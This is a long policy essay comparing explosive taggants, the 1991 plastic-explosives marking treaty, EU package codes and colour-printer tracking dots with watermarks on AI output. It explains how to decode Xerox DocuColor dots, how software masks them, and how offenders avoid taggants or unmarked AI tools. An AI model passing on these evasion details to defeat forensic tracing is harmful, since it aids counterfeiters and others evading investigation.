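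The powder committee's figures make the case for including gunpowder look weaker than it did in 1980. Powder bombs caused about 10 deaths, 100 injuries and $1 million in damage a year, and only one or two bombings a year were terrorist attacks. But the committee considered the potential for terrorism important, since such attacks are meant to frighten many more people than they injure. A powder bomb had exploded at the Atlanta Olympics in 1996. The Unabomber, who sent bombs to academics and businesspeople for 17 years, used commercial smokeless powder in his first seven attacks. He then switched to his own mixtures, even though no taggant law gave him a reason to.

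Neither side could tell how much a taggant would add without knowing how often police already solved bombings of each kind. The committee recommended a single national database that would include whether a suspect had been identified and convicted.

### What happened in Britain

British authorities tried to keep bombers from getting explosives, rather than marking the explosives so they could be traced after a blast. The Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1980 that the army or police in Britain and Ireland supervised commercial explosives down to the individual stick and detonator. Most bombs there had homemade fillings. In West Germany, which relied on permits and surveillance, about 85 percent of bombs had them. These figures include incendiary devices, so homemade fillings may have been less common among explosive bombs.

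In 1997, officials at the Ministry of Defence in London told a delegation from the National Research Council that their controls had forced the Irish Republican Army (IRA) to make its own explosives, which they counted as a success. But the homemade material took up more space, so the bombs had grown from about the size of a beer keg to a lorry-load. A 1972 law required manufacturers to dilute fertiliser sold in Ireland to make it harder to turn into explosives, and the bombers found ways around that too. The officials still believed that the change had reduced the number of bombings.

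So the controls may have stopped amateurs while pushing a well-organised group towards larger bombs. But the IRA had money, sympathisers on farms and decades in which to learn, whereas most American bombers acted alone and only once. Taggants also leave explosives on sale, which gives a bomber less reason to change materials than a police guard on every stick of dynamite does. Britain is therefore poor evidence of how many ordinary bombers would adapt to taggants.

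### AI models that add no mark

The AI counterpart of an untagged explosive is an open-weight model that adds no watermark. The main reason to expect bombers not to switch to untagged explosives was that making their own could kill them. That reason hardly applies to software, because a failed attempt with an unfamiliar model just wastes some time.

Habit may still keep many people on marked services. The best-known chatbots and image generators take no technical skill to use, and someone who makes a fake picture of a classmate on impulse may never think about a watermark. The police chiefs thought taggants would work best against a similar offender, the angry bomber.

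A watermark's reach, like a taggant's, can be estimated by multiplying the share of harmful items that come from marked tools by the share of those items in which the mark is still readable. For example, if 60 percent of harmful items came from marked tools and 80 percent of those marks were still readable, a detector could recognise 48 percent of harmful items. If half the offenders who used marked tools then switched to unmarked ones, the figure would fall to 24 percent.

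The share of offenders who use unmarked tools probably varies widely by type of abuse. Mainstream services prohibit sexual images of children and try to block requests for them, so people who want to make such images have a strong reason to use a model without those restrictions, whether or not anyone requires watermarks. A mark would matter mainly when a mainstream service's safeguards fail, because investigators could use it to identify which company may hold the account records.

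Fraud and political influence campaigns are different, because a request for a polite email or a political comment looks harmless and a mainstream service may well fulfil it. But many scam messages and social media posts fall below the 200-token threshold for watermarks in the EU's code of practice. Like the gunpowder exemption, this threshold has a sound technical basis but excludes something offenders often use. A watermark in a cloned voice will not protect someone who hears the voice over the telephone unless the phone or the network checks for the watermark automatically.

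These expectations are based on offenders' incentives, not measured shares, and the shares are harder to measure for AI output than for explosives. A laboratory can often identify dynamite or gunpowder from its residue without a taggant. But a picture with no watermark could have come from an open-weight model, a commercial service that adds no mark, a marked service whose mark someone removed, or a camera. Counting detected watermarks would therefore miss the content that a mandate fails to reach.

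Other sources of data are also biased. An AI company that reports on accounts it has closed for abuse can count only abuse of its own service. Police who examine a suspect's computer are more likely to find a model installed there than to learn about every online service he has used. Useful statistics would record the tool used in each case, how investigators identified it, and whether it normally adds a mark. The powder committee proposed much the same remedy for bombings.

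### The value of a partial mark

Supporters of marking can reasonably argue that it can be worthwhile even if it misses the most capable offenders. American figures allow a rough test of this. If every terrorist and criminal evaded the taggants, and police never looked for taggants in vandals' bombings, that would leave the 340 bombings a year by people whom the Office of Technology Assessment called mentally disturbed. If their bombs contained the same mix of fillers as everyone else's, tagging both high explosives and gunpowder would cover about 220 of those 340, and tagging high explosives alone would cover about 105.

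At the office's baseline cost of $25 million a year for identification taggants, the broader programme would have cost roughly $110,000 in 1979 dollars for each of those 220 bombings, and would have provided a possible clue rather than a conviction. There was much to improve, since police brought someone to trial for fewer than one bombing in ten. But a skilled group could have put many of the worst bombings beyond the programme's reach, so counting cases makes the programme look better than counting casualties would.

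Marking is easier to justify on cost for AI, because a watermark adds so little to the cost of producing text or a picture. It could be worth having even if it worked only against careless offenders. The harder objection is that people may come to treat unmarked pictures as genuine, so that a fake without a watermark may pass for a photograph. Explosives don't raise this problem, because a bombing is obvious whether or not the explosive contained taggants.

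The Office of Technology Assessment warned of a similar danger with bomb detectors, writing that "failure to detect a bomb cannot be taken as proof that no bomb exists". A system that found half of all bombs would be useful only for screening, but one that found 99.9 percent could justify some confidence that a building was safe.

The same reasoning applies to pictures. Suppose that 20 out of every 100 disputed pictures are synthetic, and that a detector finds a mark in half of those and never flags a genuine one. Of the 90 pictures without a detected mark, 10 are synthetic. When no mark is found, the chance that a picture is fake drops from one in five to one in nine, which is far from proof that it is genuine. If the detector found a mark in 99.9 percent of synthetic pictures, that chance would be about one in 4,000.

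Those odds hold only for an average disputed picture. If the likely forger is a government or a criminal group that uses its own unmarked model, a missing mark is almost no evidence that the picture is real, and the chance of a fake stays near one in five. The risk of being fooled grows as more companies add marks, because people will get used to seeing them on synthetic pictures and become more likely to trust unmarked ones.

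Companies can reduce this risk by reporting "no watermark found" rather than "authentic", which was one of Gemini's inaccurate answers about the doctored White House photograph. They can also name the companies whose marks their detector can read, so that readers know how many others it has not checked. This would help careful readers, though many people will see only a picture without a label.

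## Marked explosives in practice: Switzerland, the 1991 treaty and EU package codes

American forecasts of how much taggants would help the police relied on interviews and guesses. Switzerland has required identification taggants in commercial explosives since 1980, so its casework is the best evidence, and nearly the only evidence, of what happens under a mandate. *Erläuterungen zur Änderung der Verordnung über explosionsgefährliche Stoffe*, an explanatory report from about 2009 by the Swiss federal police (fedpol), describes Switzerland as the only country with such a law. Other governments chose different marks. A 1991 treaty required a detection marker in plastic explosives, and the EU later required a unique code on every package.

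### The Swiss law

In the 1960s and 1970s Switzerland suffered a series of attacks, including a bomb on a Swissair flight out of Zurich in 1970 and explosions that opponents of nuclear energy set off at power lines. Other European countries also complained that Swiss explosives were too easy to get. Farmers and companies did not have to lock them up. Parliament passed a new explosives law in 1977, which took effect in 1980.

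Swiss officials told ATF that taggants were "one tiny part" of this law. Buyers had to take a course and pass an examination, and the fee of 900 to 2,500 francs put many farmers off using explosives. Buyers also needed a certificate from the local police showing any criminal convictions, psychological problems or substance abuse. A small user could buy up to 25 kilograms in three months, no more than 5 kilograms at a time, and had to return anything left over or apply for a new licence. Sellers had to keep a record of each buyer's name for five years. Everyone had to lock explosives away, and according to the National Research Council, this rule cut the number of retailers from 200 or 300 to fewer than 50. Officials said the storage rules had drastically reduced thefts.

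The taggant rule covers only material manufactured for blasting. It exempts military explosives, exports, fireworks, smokeless powder, black powder for sport shooting, fertiliser, and explosives mixed at the blasting site. Imported blasting explosives need taggants. The exemptions cover much of what Swiss bombers use, since sporting black powder and pyrotechnic mixtures are the most common fillings in the country's pipe bombs. In the 1990s, customers could buy sporting powder without a licence, and the shop could ask for a name and address but not for identification.

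Taggants raised the price of explosives by about 10 percent, and never by more than 20 percent. At one factory in Isleten, they added about 0.13 francs per kilogram, or about 5 percent of the price of dynamite and 13 percent of the price of ammonium nitrate mixed with fuel oil. The overall increase was close to the 12 percent that the Office of Technology Assessment had forecast for packaged explosives, although its figure also included a detection marker.

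### A coarser code

At first, Swiss manufacturers had to give each type of explosive its own code, but they could not manage it. Samples often arrived at the forensic laboratory with the wrong taggant, or with two different taggants in one product, and the authorities dropped the requirement after two years. Each manufacturer now uses one code for all its products and changes it every six months, or sooner if production reaches a set limit. ATF put that limit at 300 tonnes, while the National Research Council reported 150. Each imported shipment has its own code.

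One code can therefore cover more than 50 products that go to as many as 300 distributors and users. It identifies the manufacturer and the period, but not the type of explosive, which chemists must work out from the residue. The sales records don't narrow the list much either, because sellers record the date and the buyer's name and address but not the code. Swiss police can always trace a taggant to the factory, but have trouble tracing it to the last legal buyer.

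US law, by contrast, already required a date and shift code on the packaging of high explosives, and records that tracked the code through the trade. ATF used these codes and records to help with 240 traces of recovered, stolen or abandoned explosives in 1995. Police can use this system to find a buyer, but only if they have the packaging or a record of what was on it.

The Swiss code was less specific, but this let manufacturers apply it correctly. Every time a code changes, the manufacturer sends samples of its products to the laboratory, which extracts the taggants and compares them with the manufacturer's records. A product passes if it contains at least ten current taggants for every old one. To stay within that ratio, a factory can use returned explosives for no more than 6 percent of a new batch. Officials could remember only one sample, out of about 10,000, that had no taggants.

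The laboratory also tests whether the taggants survive an explosion. It detonates 100 grams of explosive half a metre above a plastic sheet and looks for ten taggants within the central square metre. It keeps samples of the explosives for 15 years, while manufacturers and sellers have to keep their records for five. In 1997, its staff wanted sellers to keep records for 15 years too, distributors to document each transfer, and manufacturers to change codes every three months. They did not ask to go back to a separate code for each product.

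The Swiss experience is also relevant to the American dispute about safety. Swiss factories and importers had supplied about 50,000 tonnes of tagged explosives by 1996, and nobody had reported an accident or a harmful reaction caused by taggants. This is reassuring about dynamite and similar products. It is weak evidence about smokeless powder and TNT boosters, which caused the trouble in American laboratories, because Switzerland exempts smokeless powder and hardly uses TNT boosters.

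ATF concluded that the programme was reasonably effective in Switzerland but that the United States could not readily copy it. American industry made about 5 billion pounds of explosives a year, compared with 6 to 11 million in Switzerland. At one code per 300 tonnes, American manufacturers would have needed about 7,600 codes a year, well within the millions that the plastic chip allows. But many American plants run continuously, and ATF expected old taggants to mix with new ones beyond an acceptable level.

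### What the Swiss statistics show

Swiss police solved a much larger share of bomb attacks when the laboratory found taggants.

| Attacks, 1984–94 | Number | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taggants found | 63 | 28 | 44.4% |
| No taggants found | 191 | 31 | 16.2% |
| All | 254 | 59 | 23.2% |

The risk ratio of the two shares is 44.4 / 16.2, or about 2.7. The odds ratio, which compares solved with unsolved cases in each group, is (28/35) / (31/160), or about 4.1. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from about 1.8 to 4.2.

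The table uses ATF's total. The National Research Council printed the same two rows but gave the total as 54 solved, or 21.3 percent, although 28 and 31 make 59. The 54 seems to come from a different breakdown, of 23 solved cases with improvised bombs and 31 solved safe-breakings. The Council describes all 54 as cases with tagged explosives, which cannot be right, because police would then have solved 86 percent of the 63 tagged cases.

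If the 54 are instead solved cases of every kind, the whole gap may have another explanation. The Council counted 187 attacks with improvised bombs and 71 safe-breakings (258 in all, another small mismatch). Police would then have solved 12 percent of the bombings and 44 percent of the safe-breakings. A safe-breaker probably has more use for commercial explosives than someone who blows up a mailbox, so taggants may have turned up mostly in the kind of case that police were better at solving anyway.

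In an extreme case, the type of crime alone could explain the difference. If taggants made no difference and all 63 attacks with taggants were safe-breakings, police would have solved 44 percent of attacks with taggants and about 14 percent of the others, almost exactly what the Swiss reported. Probably fewer of the 63 were safe-breakings, but neither the Council nor ATF gives the number, and without it nobody can separate the effect of the taggant from the effect of the type of crime.

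The gap may also look wider than it is because the laboratory counts a bomb as untagged unless it recovers at least ten taggants. If 20 of the unsolved attacks in the second row had involved tagged explosives, the true shares would be 28 of 83 (34 percent) and 31 of 171 (18 percent), and the risk ratio would fall from 2.7 to 1.9.

A test in Israel in May 1998 shows how easily this could happen with a large bomb. ATF helped blow up a truck with a ton of blasting agent containing a pound of the plastic chips. High winds delayed the search until the next day, when searchers recovered nine identifiable taggants from about 50 pounds of debris. Under the Swiss rule, that bomb would have counted as untagged. A similar test with glass spheres yielded no identifiable taggants.

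The two groups may also differ in how much effort investigators made. The Swiss laboratory did not always try to recover taggants, and its staff asked to attend the scenes of large bombings. If the laboratory searched hardest in the cases that police also investigated hardest, cases with recovered taggants would be solved more often even if the codes did not help police.

Licensing and locked storage complicate the comparison further. Someone who used tagged dynamite had to buy it under a licence, get it from a licence holder, or steal it from a locked store whose owner had to report the theft. All three leave traces that a bomber who emptied fireworks into a pipe would not. The fall in bombings after 1980 is also inconclusive. Political change in western Europe removed many of the groups behind the earlier attacks, and the National Research Council heard that the decline was due mainly to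 this and only partly to the explosives laws.

The Swiss officials who ran the programme told ATF that there was no cause-and-effect relationship between taggants and the rate of prosecution. They also said that a taggant never directly identifies the offender. In 1996 they estimated that taggants had been among the evidence in about 15 prosecutions since the law took effect. They had not regularly collected data on effectiveness because they did not rely on statistics to justify the programme.

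Even so, the figures suggest that taggants helped solve at most about 18 extra cases in eleven years. Police solved 28 of the 63 attacks with taggants, and would have solved about 10 at the rate for the other attacks. This limit doesn't include any benefit from deterring people or tracing stolen explosives. Swiss police did value taggants for recognising stolen material and linking attacks by the same bomber, neither of which the table measures.

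The cost per case was considerable but not absurd. At the Isleten factory's figure of 0.13 francs per kilogram of explosives, taggants for 50,000 tonnes would cost 6.5 million francs. That is about 430,000 francs (roughly $290,000 at the 1998 exchange rate) for each of the 15 prosecutions. This excludes laboratory and paperwork costs, and the taggant was only one piece of evidence in each case.

The programme's reach was modest too. Only a quarter of the attacks yielded taggants, even years after the law took effect. In the rest, the explosives were exempt (such as fireworks and military explosives), old stock or homemade, or nobody recovered the taggants. The Council's yearly figures for 1989 to 1994 list dynamite 31 times, with taggants in only 10 cases. Those figures are shaky, because they list far more materials than there were bombings, but they suggest that even dynamite often went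 unmarked a decade after the mandate began.

### The treaty on plastic explosives

In December 1988 a bomb containing Semtex, a plastic explosive, destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. Plastic explosives are easy to mould and hide, and most give off so little vapour that the detectors of the time had trouble finding them. In 1989 the UN Security Council urged the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, to work out a system for marking plastic explosives. Governments adopted the resulting convention in Montreal on 1 March 1991, and it came into force in 1998.

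The convention requires each member state to ban the manufacture of unmarked plastic explosives and prevent their movement across its borders. Manufacturers must mix in a minimum concentration of one of four listed chemicals that detectors can identify. States also had to use up, destroy or mark their old stocks within three years for most civilian holdings and fifteen years for most military and police holdings. An international rule made sense because a bomber can carry an explosive made in one country onto an aircraft in another.

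Switzerland chose a chemical called DMNB as the detection marker for military and sheet explosives. According to the National Research Council, the Isleten factory did not need to add a marker to its own plastic explosive, which already contained enough nitroglycerin and nitroglycol for detectors to find. The Swiss Federal Council's explosives ordinance, *SprstV* (2000), exempts army and police explosives from identification taggants but not from the detection marker.

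It is hard to say how many attacks the treaty has prevented. A bomber who gives up on plastic explosives leaves no record, and a checkpoint that finds a bomb may have found it without the marker. The Swiss gave one discouraging example in 1997. In an ICAO experiment, they added detection markers to emulsion explosives, and the detectors flagged explosives workers and people taking heart medicine but no criminals. Guards had caught two people entering Switzerland with plastic explosives strapped to their bodies, but only because the two were acting suspiciously.

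British officials saw little value in extending markers beyond the plastic explosives covered by the treaty. They thought that a bomber could bake the marker out of an explosive, that airports might need separate detectors for marked and unmarked explosives, and that better detectors would make the marker less important. They gave these opinions the year before the treaty took effect, so they had not seen its results, but they identified its main limit. The marker helps against plastic explosives from factories that obey the rule, but not against old unmarked stock or the homemade peroxide explosive that, according to ATF in 1998, terrorists in Israel used most.

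### Codes on packages

The EU acted after the Madrid train bombings of March 2004. *EC toughens explosive regulations*, an article in the trade magazine Aggregates Business, reports that the bombers used commercially available explosives. Within two weeks of the attack, EU leaders called for greater security of explosives and bomb-making equipment. The European Commission then set up a task force of public and private experts, which produced 50 recommendations (European Commission, 2007).

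For a time, the Swiss system looked like a possible model for the EU. In August 2006, after British police said they had foiled a plot to blow up airliners, the EU's justice commissioner, Franco Frattini, wanted taggants at the top of the agenda for a conference on explosives that November, according to swissinfo's *Swiss explosives tracing attracts EU interest*. His spokesman praised the duty of Swiss producers to inform the police about the explosives they make, transport and store. He was praising the record-keeping more than the taggants, and the EU eventually adopted record-keeping.

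*Commission Directive 2008/43/EC* (2008) requires a unique code on each explosive article and on its smallest package. The code has letters for the country, three digits for the factory, and the manufacturer's own product and logistics number, together with a barcode or matrix code for scanners. It goes on every dynamite cartridge and every five metres along detonating cord. Companies may choose to add an electronic tag.

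Companies must also keep records that show who holds each explosive at any time. They must keep these records for ten years after delivery or, if they know when the explosive's life ended, for ten years after that, even if they go out of business. They must test the system regularly and give the authorities a contact who can answer questions outside office hours. The directive does not apply to ammunition, safety fuses, explosives pumped straight into the blast hole or those made on site. Very small items can carry a shorter code, or none if the sealed package carries it.

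The directive's stated aims are to prevent misuse and theft and to help police trace lost or stolen explosives. A printed code serves these aims much better than the Swiss taggant because it can distinguish individual cartridges, while the taggant only identifies half a year's output. But a thief can remove the code by tearing off the wrapper, and an explosion destroys it. The directive does not require the code to survive a blast, and it does not discuss taggants.

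The EU's marking and record-keeping rules were due to apply in April 2012. According to Aggregates Business, manufacturers and users asked for a delay so that they could develop and test common software and scanners and train people to use them. The European Commission's *Commission Directive 2012/4/EU* (2012) moved the start of marking to April 2013 and the start of the new record-keeping duties to April 2015, so for two years EU law required the codes but not the full records.

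The three schemes do different jobs.

| | Swiss taggant | 1991 detection marker | EU package code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it identifies | Manufacturer and period | Presence of plastic explosive | Individual article or package |
| Readable after an explosion | Usually | Not its purpose | No |
| Records needed | Yes, five years for sellers in the 1990s | No | Yes, ten years |
| Main use | Investigating bombings | Finding bombs beforehand | Tracing lost or stolen explosives |

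### The law today

Switzerland now uses all three. It kept the taggant and added the package codes when it adapted its rules to the EU's to remove trade barriers, as fedpol explained at the time. The January 2024 version of the ordinance still requires an evenly distributed substance that reliably shows an explosive's origin and period of manufacture after detonation. The federal explosives office approves the substance and the dose.

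Importers have to deal with both systems. Under fedpol's *Merkblatt Einfuhr von Sprengmitteln und pyrotechnischen Gegenständen*, an import leaflet updated in August 2023, they must state the taggant's code in their application and meet the separate rules on labelling and tracing. In November 2025, fedpol was still asking manufacturers to send test samples to the Forensic Institute of Zurich, and approval took up to six months. The programme has therefore lasted more than 45 years, but judging whether it has become more useful would require newer figures on solved cases.

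According to EU Monitor, a directive that has applied since April 2016 replaced the EU's general explosives law of 1993, but the 2008 code system continues alongside it. *EU legislation on explosives for civilian use*, on the Czech standards portal nlfnorm.cz, also lists the 2008 directive as current.

### Lessons for AI marks

Switzerland uses a particle in the explosive and a code on the wrapper, much as Young and colleagues recommend both a watermark and signed metadata for AI pictures. The explosives rules suggest that both kinds of mark are useful, because the detailed record helps with intact items, while the embedded mark helps with what is left after someone has stripped or destroyed the label.

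Switzerland's move to a coarser code is a reason not to put too much information in the embedded mark. Manufacturers with only a few dozen products could not reliably apply a separate code to each. Software will not make a worker's mistake of picking up the wrong taggants, but in Google's image tests the hidden message was more fragile than the mark itself, so a watermark that identifies only the company may be safer.

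Switzerland also had only three manufacturers of high explosives, so one laboratory could check samples at every change of code, keep them for comparison and get to know the people responsible. A regulator could similarly collect sample outputs from the largest AI companies whenever they change a model or watermark. It could not do this for every altered copy of an open-weight model, just as the Swiss laboratory has no reference sample for a homemade bomb.

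A single laboratory would also avoid some of the trouble caused by separate detectors, since it could hold every company's key and apply the same standard of proof. The Swiss laboratory had 15 staff and handled about 500 explosives matters a year. Such a laboratory is a sensible model for police inquiries and for auditing companies' claims, but the public needs something closer to the treaty's detection marker, a common signal that many manufacturers' detectors can recognise. However, everyone knows what to remove when the signal is common, as the British pointed out about baking out the chemical.

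The records behind a tracing mark also have to last as long as the mark. Swiss scientists could compare a taggant with a 15-year-old sample after the seller had lawfully thrown away the list of buyers. Similarly, a watermark may remain readable in a picture for decades, but it can't be traced to an account if the company has deleted its logs. A plain "made by AI" label avoids this problem because, like the detection marker, it needs no records about anyone.

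## Printer codes in practice

Makers of colour laser printers put serial numbers on people's printouts under a private arrangement with central banks and police. No known law forced them to, whereas Switzerland needed a law, a laboratory and regular checks to keep taggants in its explosives. The arrangement stayed out of the news for about a decade. The best-known code is simple enough to read by hand. Nobody has published figures on how many crimes such codes have helped to solve.

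### The DocuColor grid

That code comes from Xerox's DocuColor line, expensive high-volume machines that many print shops used. It is a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows, with either a yellow dot or a blank at each position. The printer repeats the grid across the whole page and offsets each copy slightly to separate it from its neighbours, according to EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide*.

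Columns 2 to 15 each hold one number. Their lower seven rows stand for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, from top to bottom, and the number is the sum of the values of the rows that contain a dot. Seven rows can express any number from 0 to 127, which is enough for a minute, a day of the month or two digits of a serial number.

The top row and leftmost column contain parity dots. If a column would otherwise have an even number of dots, the printer adds one in the top row to make the number odd. Dots in the leftmost column do the same for each of the seven rows below the top one. An even count in any of those rows or columns therefore means that the dots were misread.

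EFF's *DocuColor pattern interpretation* (2005), a short program that reads the grid, uses the row and column checks to correct mistakes. If a user enters one dot of a number wrongly, one row and one column fail the check, and the error lies where they cross. If several rows or columns fail, the program warns that it can't correct the errors. The checks would miss four wrong dots at the corners of a rectangle, but that is unlikely to happen by accident.

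The check dots do not prevent forgery, since anyone who knows the layout can work out a valid grid for any serial number and date. A C2PA record is harder to fake because signing it requires a secret key.

### Decoding one page

In June 2017 The Intercept posted scans of a classified National Security Agency report, leaked by Reality Winner, that were sharp enough to show the dots. Errata Security (2017), a computer-security firm, explained how to read them with EFF's program and quoted a reader who had decoded them as 6:20 on 9 May 2017 and the number 5429535218. The layout allows only one way to write each number, so the dots in each column can be worked out from this result.

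| Column | Rows with a dot | Sum | Check dot in top row | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16, 4 | 20 | Yes | Minute |
| 5 | 4, 2 | 6 | Yes | Hour |
| 6 | 8, 1 | 9 | Yes | Day |
| 7 | 4, 1 | 5 | Yes | Month |
| 8 | 16, 1 | 17 | Yes | Year |
| 11 | 16, 2 | 18 | Yes | Serial number, last two digits |
| 12 | 32, 16, 4 | 52 | No | Serial number |
| 13 | 32, 16, 4, 1 | 53 | Yes | Serial number |
| 14 | 16, 8, 4, 1 | 29 | Yes | Serial number, first two digits |
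| 15 | 32, 16, 4, 2 | 54 | Yes | Unknown |

In column 2, the dots in the rows for 16 and 4 add up to 20, the minute. The printer adds a third dot in the top row to make the number of dots odd. Column 12 has three dots, so its top position stays blank. If dirt hid the dot for 4 in column 2, the minute would appear to be 16. But that column and the row for 4 would then both have an even number of dots, so the program would restore the missing one.

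The date is in columns 6 to 8. The year has only two digits, so the program treats 70 to 99 as the 1900s and everything else as the 2000s. The serial number reads from right to left, starting at column 14, which gives 29-53-52-18. The program does not interpret columns 3, 4, 9 and 10.

People have interpreted column 15 in different ways. EFF's program prints its value without an interpretation. In the result that Errata Security quoted, 54 is the start of a ten-digit serial number, but Fortune (2017) reported it as a model number, followed by the serial number 29535218. Outsiders cannot determine which reading is correct, because EFF inferred the layout from printed pages and Xerox has not confirmed it.

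The dot grid records which machine printed a page and the minute it was printed, so identifying the user requires other records. In *Decoding Identifying Printer Information*, EFF technologist Schoen (2007) gave the serial numbers of two DocuColor machines in FedEx Kinko's copy shops, where any customer could have used them. But in an office that logs every print job, the minute may be enough to identify the employee.

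### An arrangement without a law

Much of what outsiders know about the origin of the codes comes from government documents. EFF sent information requests to ten US agencies, and the Treasury's Bureau of Engraving and Printing released documents in December 2008. Schoen said in 2007 that the Secret Service was about two years past the legal deadline for answering a 2005 request.

According to *Tracking dots in printers*, a history based on these papers and on EU documents, a group that studied colour copying for Europe's banknote printers negotiated with the copier industry in the early 1990s. The group became known as SSG-2 once Japan and North America joined. The industry was then almost entirely Japanese and worked through one trade association, the Japan Business Machine Makers Association (JBMA).

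The JBMA proposed an arrangement, described in the papers as "voluntary", in which each manufacturer would add the dots to its machines' output and send the association a list of its codes every year. The association would compile the lists for the police. The system seems to have started in 1993. Xerox and Canon had developed the code in the mid-1980s, so the marks probably predate the shared procedure for tracing them.

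Police read the codes with a program called BITMAP, which came on floppy disks and ran on an ordinary computer with a scanner. When an officer scanned a counterfeit note, the program identified only the copier's manufacturer. The officer then had to ask that company's designated contact, who identified the particular machine at no extra charge. By 1998 the disks were going to about 23 countries.

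This division of labour left the most sensitive step, tracing a page to a customer, with the manufacturers. Police who had the software still needed a company's cooperation to do it. An account-level AI watermark would work in much the same way if the provider kept both the key and the account records.

Some manufacturers were slow to help. By 1997, SSG-2 was asking its members which companies were causing problems, and it told the Secret Service to complain to the JBMA about slow replies. According to a letter that EFF obtained, SSG-2's working party found the JBMA's proposed charges reasonable, "considering the limited usage of the software". The phrase is imprecise, but it suggests that police in the 1990s were not tracing copies in bulk.

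*Tracking dots in printers* goes beyond the papers in explaining motives. It argues that the manufacturers volunteered only because they feared that governments would otherwise restrict or ban their products, and it calls the result mass surveillance. The passages it quotes contain no threat, but Peter Crean, who worked at Xerox, gave the argument some support. He told Quartz that no US law required the codes, but that some countries would have refused to import the machines without a way to trace counterfeiters. That is one man's recollection, but it makes commercial pressure a better explanation than goodwill.

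Canon gave a slightly different account when a German data-protection authority asked it about the dots in 2019. According to *Revealing Traces in printouts and scans* (2022), a study by dys2p, a group that runs a shop with a public printer in Leipzig, the company cited a voluntary industry commitment and cooperation with police at the instigation of Europol and Interpol. Canon said a confidentiality agreement prevented it from giving details. The 1990s papers are better evidence of who started the scheme, and they point to the central banks. In both accounts, the industry made a promise and did not publish its terms.

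The history also says there is no evidence that elected officials ever weighed the arguments for and against. The papers it quotes contain none, but agencies released only some of their files, so evidence of a debate could exist elsewhere. The lack of public debate is easier to establish, because hardly any members of the public knew there was anything to discuss.

### How the secret came out

The codes were never completely secret, but information about them appeared where only a specialist might look. Xerox applied for a US patent on the underlying technique in 1993 and received it in 1996, as dys2p notes. *The determination of identity and uniqueness of color laser printouts of Ricoh®* (Salim and Abdalla, 2019) cites a 2001 article about the codes in a journal for document examiners. According to Schoen, Xerox told German buyers of one DocuColor model that it contained a marking system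 because numerous governments had demanded one.

The codes became public in October 2004, when news broke that Dutch authorities were using them to track counterfeiters who had used a Canon colour laser printer. On 22 November, PC World reported that several companies hid serial numbers on colour pages and that governments, including the US government, used them against counterfeiters. EFF took up the subject after that article. The same year, a German jury gave Canon's German subsidiary a BigBrotherAward, a mock prize for harming privacy.

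EFF's team broke the DocuColor code by changing one thing at a time. When they printed the same page repeatedly on one machine, the right-hand part of the grid stayed the same while other parts increased in steps, according to Tom's Hardware's *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots*. The constant part therefore had to encode information about the machine, and the changing part had to encode the time. Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer who worked on the project, printed pages on two DocuColor 12 machines about a minute apart. He wrote on bunnie studios that he could look up each machine's serial number in its menus, which gave him a known number to compare with the dots.

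The page from 2017 still used the layout that EFF had decoded and published twelve years earlier. A manufacturer cannot easily change the format in machines it has already sold, whereas an AI company can switch to a new watermark key for its future output at any time.

Other manufacturers' codes were harder to decode. By August 2007, Schoen could read the codes of Xerox DocuColor and Dell machines and part of the one used by Epson and Konica Minolta. He described Canon's as highly chaotic. Dell's code was the Xerox pattern rotated by 90 degrees, so he suspected that the suppliers of the printing mechanisms, rather than the brands that sold the printers, had designed the codes. If so, a few suppliers could have put codes into many brands' printers. Similarly, if an AI company adds a watermark on its own servers, the output of other companies' apps built on its model will carry that watermark.

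Printers that record no date put the same pattern on every page, so the pattern can link a page to a suspect's printer even if nobody has deciphered the code.

### How many pages carry a code

EFF's list of about 200 entries draws on its own tests of many models, as well as press reports and manufacturers' statements. Roughly two thirds of the entries are marked as printing dots. None of the 14 Oki models or the four Samsung models is marked that way, and neither are most models in Xerox's Phaser line.

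EFF warns against relying on the negative results in its list, because a printer without visible yellow dots may mark its pages in another way. It stopped updating the list and added in 2017 that all recent commercial colour laser printers probably print some kind of tracking code. It had earlier explained that some of the released documents suggested a secret agreement with all major manufacturers. The warning is a sensible precaution for someone who needs to stay anonymous, but EFF inferred it from those documents rather than from testing every printer.

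Coverage looks much lower when measured in the documents people receive. The Leipzig group examined 200 documents it had received, each from a different company, association or government agency, and most dating from 2020 to 2023. It found a code on 32 of them, or 16 percent. According to its table, about 60 percent of the documents with visible colour had a code, compared with three of the roughly 150 that looked black and white.

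These figures do not contradict EFF, because the sample included inkjet printouts and the group did not know which printer had produced each page. Colour inkjets do not print the dots, as far as EFF knows, and colour lasers usually leave them out of black-and-white jobs. On the group's own Canon machine, every print or copy made in a colour or automatic mode had the code, and those made in black mode did not. The three exceptions may therefore be black text printed in a colour mode, or a form that already had dots.

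Marking only colour laser output suits the code's original purpose, because copying banknotes requires colour and the central banks were worried about good laser copiers. But most letters and leaflets need only black ink, so a typical threatening letter or political pamphlet may well have no dots. A counterfeiter can also avoid the dots by buying an inkjet printer, which is much easier than avoiding taggants by making dynamite at home.

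### The Dresden study

*Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (Richter, Escher and colleagues, 2018), from the Technical University of Dresden, is the largest published study of the codes. The researchers wanted to identify the source of a page more precisely than accidental flaws allow, since those usually reveal only the printer model. They also wanted to help people with good reason to hide the source.

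Researchers at TU Dresden analysed 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers, according to the university's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018). A German research institute that had studied the dots in 2005 supplied some of the samples. The researchers wrote software that extracts the dots from a scan, recognises the type of pattern and decodes what it can. Help Net Security's *Researchers release app that masks printers’ tracking dots* reports that they found dots in prints from most of the machines and identified four types of pattern, one of which was new to the public.

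The dot patterns hold 48, 64, 69 and 98 bits, according to The Recycler's *German researchers can evade printer security dots*. The largest matches the DocuColor grid without its check dots, which has 14 columns of seven positions, or 98 in total. The hidden message in Google's SynthID-O has 136 bits, so an AI-generated picture could hold all the data in a DocuColor page's dots.

The Dresden software, deda, can also mask a code. It clears dots from the blank areas of a scan, and it can add dots to a new printout so that a reader can no longer tell which ones identify the machine. In 2007, Schoen considered adding decoy dots but at first doubted that it would work. An experiment with an HP printer made him more hopeful, but he still did not know how anyone could be sure the code was hidden.

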